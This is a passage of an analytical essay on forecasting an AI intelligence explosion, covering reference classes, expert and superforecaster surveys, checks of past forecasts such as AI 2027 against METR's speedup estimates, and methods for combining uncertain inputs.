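More seriously, the method deliberately ignores how close AI already is to the goal. In 2021 Davidson thought this made near-term forecasts too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Now that AI does a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, the omission probably makes forecasts of research automation too low.

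### Chips, crops and drugs

Other reference classes concern what happens after AI research is automated. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across several industries. Keeping chip density doubling at the pace of Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In drug development, research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while research productivity fell to about a fifth of its 1970 level.

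NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* reports that crop yields grew 1.5 percent a year from 1960, but only because research kept growing. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the same findings, research effort on corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton rose between 3-fold and 25-fold, depending on the crop.

Falling research productivity in other industries does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. Whether one occurs depends on r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort, which varies widely between industries. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell at similar rates for chips and crop yields, about 7 and 5 percent a year. Yet over 40 years, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r is around 5. Crop yields did not quite double over a period of the same length, while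 research effort doubled between 1.6 and 4.6 times, so r is between 0.2 and 0.5.

The value of r is far above the threshold of 1 if AI resembles chips and far below it if AI resembles corn. Software seems closer to chips, since researchers do not have to wait for a growing season. But the comparison also depends on units. Doubling a chip's density is a different kind of achievement from doubling a field's yield, and neither shows how much research labor would come from doubling AI software efficiency.

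### Technologies that help to improve themselves

Chips also help engineers design better chips. This feedback loop operated for decades with an r of about 5, yet chip density grew at a steady pace. Better chips made engineers more productive but could not replace them. The number of researchers grew by about 7 percent a year rather than in proportion to chip density.

*Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 Hyperdimensional essay by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes "weak recursion", in which people use a technology to make more of it. Ball considers this the historical norm. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railroads carried the materials for new railroads. In "strong recursion", which Ball says has never happened, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball reads METR's finding of doubled progress at Anthropic as weak recursion,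 since people probably still specify most of the tasks, but he expects that weak recursion could soon make AI progress faster than it has ever been.

This reference class can settle little, because estimates from Laplace's rule depend heavily on how a forecaster defines and counts past cases. Counting four earlier feedback loops (iron, railroads, software and chips) and no explosions gives a 1/6 chance that the next loop explodes, while dividing the same history into 50 loops gives 1/52. Strong recursion has no past cases, so the rule returns its starting value of 1/2, which reflects only a lack of evidence.

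People who favor ordinary technologies as the reference class sometimes accept that AI could stop following the pattern of earlier technologies. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defends treating AI as a normal technology "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Ordinary technologies may therefore be a good guide to how AI spreads through the economy but not to whether such a break will happen.

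### Ten thousand years of economic growth

The world economy has accelerated before. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described its history as three eras of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry), each roughly a hundred times faster than the last. Hanson thought this pattern, which contains only two transitions, weakly suggested that another era might begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

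Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single accelerating process to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model allows for random shocks such as plagues and wars, and its growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy. As with other curves of this kind, projected output reaches infinity on a finite date. The median date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063.

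Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, and a similar projection has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, evidently joking, extended the historical trend in population and got an infinite number of people on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth peaked eight years after they published and has since fallen by half.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and predicting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, so nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than the model predicted. Roodman's smooth curve implies growth of more than 6 percent a year by 2019, but output grew by only 3.7 percent a year over the previous 19 years, doubling in that time.

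The 16-year range covers random shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong form. History is also only one run of the process being modeled. In Roodman's simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, one path exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not exploded by 5000 CE.

Growth theory may explain both the long acceleration in economic growth and its recent steadiness. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, acceleration depends on this link between output and population. The link broke when richer families began having fewer children.

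AI that could replace human workers might restore the loop, because companies could spend revenue on more AI workers. The growth record is therefore relevant to an intelligence explosion, but it supports the mechanism much better than any date. The year 2047 comes from a curve that assumes the loop never broke. The record also covers the whole economy, including farms and factories, while a software-driven explosion could happen inside one company well before it affected world output.

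### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Technology sometimes improves abruptly, though forecasters who doubt an intelligence explosion often say that it improves gradually. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the research group AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for abrupt jumps and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate all at once. Explosives, for example, had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

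About a third of the trends in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* had at least one discontinuous jump, but that is probably too high for technology in general. The researchers drew the trends from 21 case studies they had picked because progress in them might have been discontinuous. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these, or 8 percent of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. Both figures cover the whole history of a technology, so neither gives the chance of a jump in the next ten years.

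The size of a jump can depend on the curve a researcher draws through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was linear or exponential. But it was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the curve that warships had been following, which approached infinity in the late 1860s. The ship lost money, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

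Some jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold before it could do the task being measured. Airplanes improved faster than ships from 1903 onward, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could finally fly that far. They then crossed about four times as fast as the best liners. Research automation might work similarly. As long as AI needs people for some steps, those people limit the speed of the whole project. Once AI no longer needs them, years of accumulated improvement could speed up research all at once.

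That analogy supports a jump in the pace of research, but not a self-reinforcing acceleration. Egyptian builders raised the height of the tallest structure from 13 meters to 146.5 meters in about a century, and then nobody built a taller one for almost four thousand years. In other cases, the jump began a faster trend. A new class of ceramic superconductors raised the record temperature from about 30 to over 90 kelvin by 1987, and it reached about 125 kelvin the following year.

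### Mathematics in 2026

A field that AI has just transformed might be a better guide than pyramids or corn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues that mathematics is a preview of AI research. In 2024, AI models could barely solve high school competition problems. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

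The same events undermine one of Davidson's reference classes, mathematical conjectures. The yearly rate of 1/170 for this class came from AI Impacts' data on how long human mathematicians had taken to resolve conjectures. At that rate, about 6 of every 100 open conjectures would be resolved in a decade. Davidson considered these data better than those for any other class, but they came from a period when only people did the work. According to Patel, AI had produced hundreds of important results by November 2026.

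How far the lesson carries over depends partly on how easily a machine can check answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate a large supply of mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers check out, and train on them. Some AI research is similar, since a program can time how fast training code runs or measure how well a small model predicts text. But these measurements are noisier than proof checks, and they can mislead because an algorithm that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

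Testing an idea in mathematics also takes few resources. Suppose one idea in 200 works. If each test takes almost no computing power, AI can try all 200. If each test instead takes 1 percent of a company's experimental computing power for a week, finding one success uses the entire supply for two weeks. Better judgment that raised the success rate to one in 20 would cut this to about a day and a half. Researchers who can tell which experiments to run are therefore more valuable to a company when each experiment takes more computing power.

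AI's record in mathematics provides the least evidence about the ability to ask powerful questions or find profound new areas of the field. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little sign that AI can do either. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians value understanding, but a company will use a training method that nobody understands as long as it works.

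This is a good reply about goals, but finding out what works still takes resources. Patel cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas. If so, AI that connects known ideas might find many such inventions. But in 2015, researchers would have had to pick that combination out of many others, and small experiments would have understated its advantage.

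In an earlier case, success in mathematics did not carry over as expected. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the creator of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel recalls once asking him whether an AI that won gold at the Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be another benchmark, and Patel now agrees. The interview also discusses how it can take a century to confirm that a conceptual advance in mathematics was worthwhile, so even in mathematics AI has advanced mainly where feedback is quick.

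Direct evidence from AI companies shows a similar gap. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* cites OpenAI's figures for the first seven months of 2026, when its models completed, without human help, only 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Anthropic's chart for the same field showed that AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work but completed none of it fully autonomously. The comparison with mathematics is therefore strongest for optimizing code and running small experiments. It is much weaker for choosing research directions and testing ideas at full scale, which full automation also requires.

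### Weighting, adjusting and bounding

When several reference classes seem relevant, a forecaster can average their forecasts. Giving equal weight to the two Laplace forecasts of 12 and 40 percent yields 26 percent, but the forecaster has to justify the weights. Davidson sets initial weights by intuition and then updates them using the historical record. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/50 and 1/1000. The first implied a 59 percent chance of success by 2026, and the second 7 percent. After 70 years of failure, the weights shift only moderately, to 31 and 69 percent, and the combined forecast for the next ten years is 3 percent.

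Another approach starts from one class and adjusts it for a known difference. Davidson's basic estimate was a 4 percent chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. The number of AI researchers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research as a whole. If progress depends on growth in total research effort, the estimate rises to 8 percent. If it depends on growth in computing power instead, Davidson's central estimate rises to 15 percent. Each adjustment depends on a theory of what drives progress, and choosing between these two reasonable theories nearly doubles the forecast. Davidson's final estimate, a weighted average that includes some chance that AGI is impossible, was 8 percent, and plausible inputs gave anything from 1 to 18 percent.

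The most cautious option is to use a reference class only as a bound. AGI would be one of many possible transformative developments, so its probability in a given year cannot exceed the probability that at least one such development occurs that year. This argument doesn't require AGI to resemble the steam engine. Similarly, the history of chip design shows that a feedback loop with an r above 1 is not enough for an explosion while people still do the research, even if chips and AI have little in common.

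Bounds are often loose, though. Davidson's outer limits of 1/3000 and 1/50 give a probability of anywhere from 0.3 to 8 percent that AI research will be fully automated within ten years, counting from 1956. Bounds can also go out of date. The limit of 1/130 assumes that the chance of a transformative development in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, so if AI doubled the overall pace of technological progress, the limit would double to about 1/65.

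## Using expert judgment and the record of past forecasts

Choosing reference classes and their weights already takes judgment, so an alternative is to ask well-informed people directly for a probability. They can use knowledge that no data set contains. For example, a researcher who has supervised AI agents for a year knows which mistakes they still make. But the probability a person gives also reflects their habits and loyalties, and nobody can separate these from their knowledge using the number alone. The usual safeguard is to compare people's earlier forecasts with what happened.

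### Records that cover three years

The best records belong to superforecasters, people who finished in the top 2 percent of a large forecasting tournament or did very well on a public forecasting site. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts had made in 2022 on 38 questions about risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters did better than biosecurity and virology experts at predicting the results of a trial that tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

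The 38 questions had answers by mid-2025, three years after people made the forecasts. No one has a comparable record on questions that take decades to settle, or on events without precedent.

Some recent forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 6 percent a year if the yearly chance is constant. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

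In April 2026 the institute asked the same panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey closed. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. Reaching eight hours from the Mythos result takes 1.4 more doublings, which would come in early 2027 even at the old pace of one every seven months.

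### Six years of progress in two

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on the acceleration of AI progress. They asked 8 people with experience in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that growth in two years. The median AI forecasting expert gave a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

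The survey then asked participants to suppose that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent.

The second pair of answers is informative because the first pair combines two questions: whether AI will be able to do the research, and whether progress will then speed up. The groups gave nearly the same answer to the second question, so most of their disagreement was probably about the first, which researchers can settle by testing AI systems. Treating each group's medians as one person's beliefs gives

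P(speedup) = P(speedup if AI passes) × P(passes) + P(speedup if it fails) × P(fails)

The superforecasters' 8 percent must be at least 18 percent times the chance they gave AI of passing, so they can't have put that chance above 44 percent. The experts' 20 and 20.5 percent are so close that they must either have been almost sure AI would pass or have thought the result mattered little. The 44 percent is only a rough guide, because medians taken across different people don't have to fit this relationship exactly.

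Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration would be unlikely even after AI passed the test. The deadline may be part of the reason, since the two-year period has to start by the beginning of 2027. Someone who expected full automation in 2028 and an explosion in 2029 would have given a low probability.

Passing RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks, would have changed few participants' minds, because many already expected AI to pass it by 2027. Participants would have changed their views more if a panel of experts had agreed that AI can replace human researchers. In that case, the expert participants thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

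Eighteen participants are too few to represent any wider group. With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth- and fifth-highest answers, so replacing one expert could change it a lot. Participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently.

The 8 percent estimate now looks too low. Multiplying the 1.9-fold acceleration that Epoch AI found in April 2024 by the more recent doubling at Anthropic gives almost four times the earlier pace, and the survey's threshold was three times. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different sets of models and measure index points rather than effective compute. The faster pace would also have to last two years to meet the threshold.

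### Why researchers disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews sought the reasons behind the researchers' views rather than probabilities. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

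Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned limited computing power, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

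Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had watched earlier predictions of AI's limits fail one after another. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and to a culture that rewards criticism. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

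Each group also has reasons to lean the way it does. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and these companies need to impress investors, while academics need to impress reviewers. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would cancel these biases only if the biases were equally large, and nobody has measured them.

The counts do not show how common each view is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 14 percent agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 participants were found through contacts and referrals. One researcher sorted the interviews into themes, and no second person checked the sorting.

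The interviews are also less independent of other evidence than they seem. Several participants cited METR's time horizon, and one suggested predicting a date by counting the doublings left before AI could handle a 40-hour task. A forecaster who combines this opinion with an extrapolation of the same trend counts the trend twice.

### Surveys about different milestones

Two surveys from 2026 produced dates that look about twenty years apart, but they asked about different things.

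| Who answered | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, April–May | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
| Superforecasters, April–May | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
| Anthropic staff, August | AI can do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model | end of 2030 (median) |
| Anthropic staff, August | Nobel-level discovery by AI | 91% expect it by 2030 |
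| US adults, August | Nobel-level discovery by AI | 39% expect it by 2030 |

The Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding standard for artificial general intelligence. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. AI could take over AI research long before it met this standard in law or accounting. A company might also keep such a system for its own use instead of selling it.

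The 2050 date also assumes that the milestone is reached before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, so the overall chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is about 40 percent. If we interpolate between the published percentiles, the overall chance passes 50 percent in about 2057.

The survey also asked when most panelists would agree that the milestone had arrived, which could be later than its actual arrival. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics objected to how it had interpreted a similarly worded question about what panelists would later conclude.

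Anthropic's survey came closer to research automation. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 1,334 staff responded and that a parallel poll covered 10,980 US adults. The 95 percent figure, from ITHome's *Anthropic 内部调查*, is still short of full automation. If people did the last 5 percent of the work at today's speed, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to a factor of 20.

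According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of Anthropic staff and a similar share of the public thought current AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected AI to manage this by 2027, compared with 38 percent of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that if access to better models explained the gap, the groups should also have disagreed about what current AI can do. This argument is not decisive, because staff may know more about how fast models are improving than about what they can do outside the company.

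Staff also have an interest in the answer, because Anthropic sells AI and its value depends on what people expect AI to do. Their optimism may be justified, but the survey can't show whether it is. The 1,334 staff in the survey see the same internal results, so their forecasts are far from independent.

### Comparing speedup forecasts with the outcome

Forecasts of AI's effect on the pace of progress can now be checked, but only after they are converted to the same quantity. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Converting METR's wider range in the same way gives 1.2 to 2.6.

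The speedups in AI 2027 apply only to algorithmic progress. In its scenario, algorithms improve 50 percent faster by early 2026. If half of all progress comes from algorithms and the rest from hardware that AI doesn't speed up, overall progress would be 1.25 times as fast.

| Forecast or estimate | When made | AI's effect on overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario, for early 2026 | April 2025 | 1.25 |
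| Greenblatt, for the present | April 2026 | 1.15 |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | before November 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Kwa's uplift of 2 to 2.8, converted with Greenblatt's rule | July 2026 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Kokotajlo's model settings, for November 2026 | August 2026 | less than a 4% chance of 1.7 |
| METR, for October 2026 | November 2026 | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.6) |

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. The forecast for the whole year, which thezvi reports, was not much higher. The 1.7 figure is for October, so the forecast is better compared with an average for 2026. If AI's effect rose from 1.1 in January to 1.2 in May and 1.7 in October, then stayed there, that average would be about 1.4. The forecast would then be only a little too low, and if the true figure for October is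 near the bottom of METR's range, there was no miss.

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to thezvi. Kwa came closest, using a simple calculation based on Anthropic's published code output, but noted that others at METR disagreed. One good result doesn't show the method is reliable, particularly since Kwa was estimating what had already happened and the others were mostly predicting.

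In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt identifies a specific error in an earlier forecast. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long. Greenblatt had also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but revised this to "a decent amount faster". An explained error like this is more useful to other forecasters than a score, because they can check whether they have made the same error.

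AI 2027 has a mixed record. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Lifland used METR's estimate to calculate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. But AI's time horizon at 80 percent success has lagged behind the scenario's faster curve. The Mythos preview had only just passed three hours in May 2026, months after the curve reached four, and Naam finds a larger gap on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. AI therefore seems to have sped up research at shorter time horizons than the forecast assumed, so the forecast's success on the speedup gives little support to the time-horizon extrapolation it used to date the superhuman coder.

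### Later dates, then earlier ones

AI 2027 was a scenario, and its dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo explained that things were going somewhat slower than the scenario and gave a new estimate of "around 2030". But most of the change in the forecasts came from rebuilding the model.

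The dates began moving earlier again in early 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. Within three months, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved about three years earlier.

Such reversals do not by themselves show poor judgment. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 15 percent chance, and new evidence later raises some of those forecasts to 50 percent. Half of the events with raised forecasts will happen. Up to 30 percent of the forecasts can therefore make this jump without any mistake, since a larger share would mean that more than 15 percent of all the events happen. A forecaster who makes such jumps more often is either starting too low or overreacting to new evidence.

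Revisions that keep going in one direction would be a clearer warning, and in 2026 many did. Cotra made forecasts on January 14 and the following month considered those on software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The technical workers METR surveyed that spring estimated that AI's effect on the value of their work had risen from 1.3-fold to 2-fold in a year, but they expected it to reach only 2.5-fold in the next. In 2025, however, the AI Futures Project had revised its forecasts toward later dates, so correcting every forecast toward earlier dates would also have failed for part of the time.

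### Many forecasts of one history

Greenblatt, Cotra and the institute's panel underestimated AI's progress on software during the same few months. They knew about each other's work, relied on many of the same measurements and were surprised by the same generation of AI agents, so their misses are closer to one shared mistake than to several independent ones.

Statisticians can estimate how much such overlap matters. If n forecast errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as

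n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With 38 questions, as in the institute's accuracy study, a correlation of 0.3 leaves the equivalent of about three. Nobody knows the true correlation for forecasts of AI progress, but questions about software, research and AI company revenue in the same year probably have a good deal in common.

Accurate short-term forecasts may also not show which long-term view is right. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But the report notes that people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades, largely because Erdil is less confident than Lifland that benchmarks measure progress toward it well. Even perfect benchmark forecasts would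 not show which of them is right.

The recent acceleration also leaves open whether an explosion or a stall will follow. Suppose three views start with a one-third chance each: AI speeds up research only slightly, AI speeds it up a lot but progress then stalls, or AI speeds it up a lot and an explosion follows. If the acceleration METR found had a 4 percent chance under the first view and a 30 percent chance under each of the others, METR's report lowers the first view to 6 percent and raises the others to 47 percent each. An explosion is now more likely than before, but still only as likely as a stall, because the events of 2026 were equally likely under both views.

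## Combining weak evidence and choosing what to measure next

A forecaster who cannot tell whether an intelligence explosion or a stall is coming still has to assign a probability to each. This mostly means carrying the uncertainty in every input through to the forecast and allowing for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

### How errors combine

Take again a milestone that would need five human-only years at a speedup of 5, for a central forecast of one year. Suppose each input could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, and treat that range as a 90 percent interval that follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The forecast could then be wrong, either way, by a factor of

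3^√(2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It is zero if the errors are independent, and positive if a forecaster who overestimates the human-only time tends to overestimate the speedup too.

| Correlation ρ | 90 percent range for the milestone |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 to 20 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months to 3 years |
| 0 | 11 weeks to 4.7 years |
| −0.5 | 8 weeks to 6.7 years |
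| −1 | 6 weeks to 9 years |

A positive correlation between human-only time and speedup narrows the range of calendar times, because the errors partly cancel when one is divided by the other. For example, FutureSearch's forecasters expected about a fifth of Kokotajlo and Lifland's speedup, but they also gave a shorter human-only time, so their calendar time was only three times as long.

Uncertainty about computing power has the opposite effect. If AI research depends heavily on new chips, people working with fixed hardware will take longer than the past pace suggests, and automated researchers will speed up the work by less. Both effects delay the milestone. Much of the disagreement about both inputs stems from disagreement about computing power, so a forecaster who assumes their errors are independent will probably give too narrow a range.

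Errors can also carry over from one milestone to the next. Suppose a forecast has three consecutive gaps between milestones, each with a central estimate of one year and a range of 11 weeks to 4.7 years. If the errors are independent, the total ranges from about 1.4 to 11 years. Its central value is almost four years, not three, because a gap can overrun by several years but cannot finish more than a year early. If one mistaken assumption affects all three gaps equally, the total ranges from under eight months to 14 years. AI 2027's takeoff forecast is closer to the second case, because all its human-only times depend on one judgment about the first human-only time.

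By the same arithmetic, if the errors are independent, knowing the speedup exactly would narrow the one-year forecast only to between four months and three years, because the human-only time would still be uncertain. In actual estimates, the gap between the two uncertainties is larger. By METR's figures, AI currently multiplies the pace of progress at Anthropic by between 1.2 and 2.6, a factor of about 1.5 either way. Kokotajlo and Lifland's human-only time for the step to a superintelligent researcher ran from 2.3 to 380 years, a factor of about 13 either way. Future speedups are much less certain than today's, but even a perfect forecast of them would not remove most of the uncertainty from the human-only time.

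### Allowing for the wrong model

Every input to a forecast needs a range, including those that look like data. The original AI 2027 timelines model started every simulation from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own graph showed wide error bars. A computational physicist writing as titotal objected to this in a June 2025 critique of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that nearly all the inputs should have been uncertain, and thought most AI timeline forecasts had the same fault.

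Ranges for the inputs still assume that the equation is right. A forecaster can allow for other equations by giving each a weight. Suppose the model with a central forecast of one year gets a weight of 50 percent. It implies a 77 percent chance of reaching the milestone within two years. A second model, in which a shortage of chips keeps the speedup low, has a central forecast of four years with the same relative spread, so it implies 23 percent. It gets a weight of 30 percent. The last 20 percent is for the chance that both models are wrong, and the forecaster guesses that the milestone would then have a 10 percent chance:

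0.5 × 77% + 0.3 × 23% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 47%

No evidence supports the guess of 10 percent, but its effect on the answer is limited. Raising the guess from 0 to 100 percent would raise the answer from 45 to 65 percent.

Forecasters should average probabilities rather than dates. If one model's forecast is 2028 and another's is 2048, averaging the dates gives 2038, which may be unlikely under both models.

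Allowing for the possibility that a model is wrong also changes how a forecaster should react to surprises. Under the AI Futures Project's model, the speedup that its forecasters calculated from METR's report had less than a 4 percent chance. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model was badly wrong, and that such a speedup had a 30 percent chance in that case. After the report, they should put the chance that the model is badly wrong at about 45 percent. Someone who hadn't allowed for error could explain the surprise only with extreme versions of the same model.

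Modelers can test which assumptions matter by changing one input at a time or by running the model backward to see what it implies about the past. titotal ran AI 2027's timelines model backward and found that it implied AI had made algorithmic progress 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the model's forecasters, had estimated the gain at 3 to 30 percent. Mowshowitz accepted the calculation but noted that AI's help could have been small until 2025 and then grown quickly, in which case the model needed a different curve.

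Mowshowitz also suggests that modelers need to justify a choice only if it affects the outcome. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but testing each choice separately can miss the combined effect of two, such as slow automation and steeply diminishing returns in Kwa's model.

### Naming the events that would change a forecast

Some forecasts have a condition that is easy to overlook. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, for example, assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If the chance is 60 percent without a slowdown, and there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out 2027, the overall chance falls to 45 percent, even though nobody's view of the technology has changed.

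Conditions are more useful when they refer to something people will soon observe. After METR's report, the forecaster gives 47 percent to an explosion, 47 percent to a stall and 6 percent to AI barely speeding up research. The forecaster could choose an event whose probability differs across these three cases, such as Anthropic's models improving at least 1.5 times as fast in 2027 as in 2026. Suppose this has a 70 percent chance if an explosion is coming, 15 percent if a stall is coming and 5 percent if AI barely speeds up research. If it happens, the probability of an explosion rises to 82 percent, and if it does not, the probability falls to 24 percent.

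Writing these numbers down in advance prevents the forecaster from deciding afterward that the result fit all along. But the event has to be measurable. METR's estimate of the last acceleration ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, so a true increase of 1.5 could easily be mistaken for noise unless the index improves.

A detailed scenario comes true only if every detail does. If it has ten details, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has an 11 percent chance. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each is unlikely. The scenario's timing matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. His median had moved later by publication, but nearly everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. That is a good reason to write the story, though many readers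 will take it to mean that 2027 is likely.

### Whether guessed inputs are better than none

Titotal criticized particular errors in AI 2027's timelines model, and also thought the model had neither a strong theoretical basis nor a good fit to past data. AI 2027 came with five research supplements and published code, and a video about it drew millions of views. Titotal most opposed "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". Titotal recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and declined to offer a rival forecast.

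Mowshowitz replied that people cannot wait for better models before making decisions, and that the usual alternative to a model with guessed inputs is a number someone made up. Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available. He thought publishing it let others see where the estimates came from, criticize them and build on them.

Titotal's own work supports the claim that people can check explicit guesses. The supplement fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would reach the top of the scale. Titotal read the code and found that the simulation never used the curve and instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Nobody could have found this fault if the forecasters had only asserted that AI would automate coding by 2027. Lifland said that the curve had informed the dates, but promised to make clear that the simulation did not use it directly. The forecasters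 paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and Lifland's revised model gave dates a year or two later.

But as one of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out, peer review normally happens before publication, and most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before the critique came out. Checking also improved the model's structure more than its guesses, because no one can yet test an estimate of how long a future AI system will take to get from short coding tasks to large projects.

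The corrections may not have made the dates more accurate. The AI Futures Project's dates moved about three to five years later with its December 2025 model, then back toward 2027 within a year. Titotal was right about many of the model's faults, but they weakened the argument for an early date without providing evidence for a late one.

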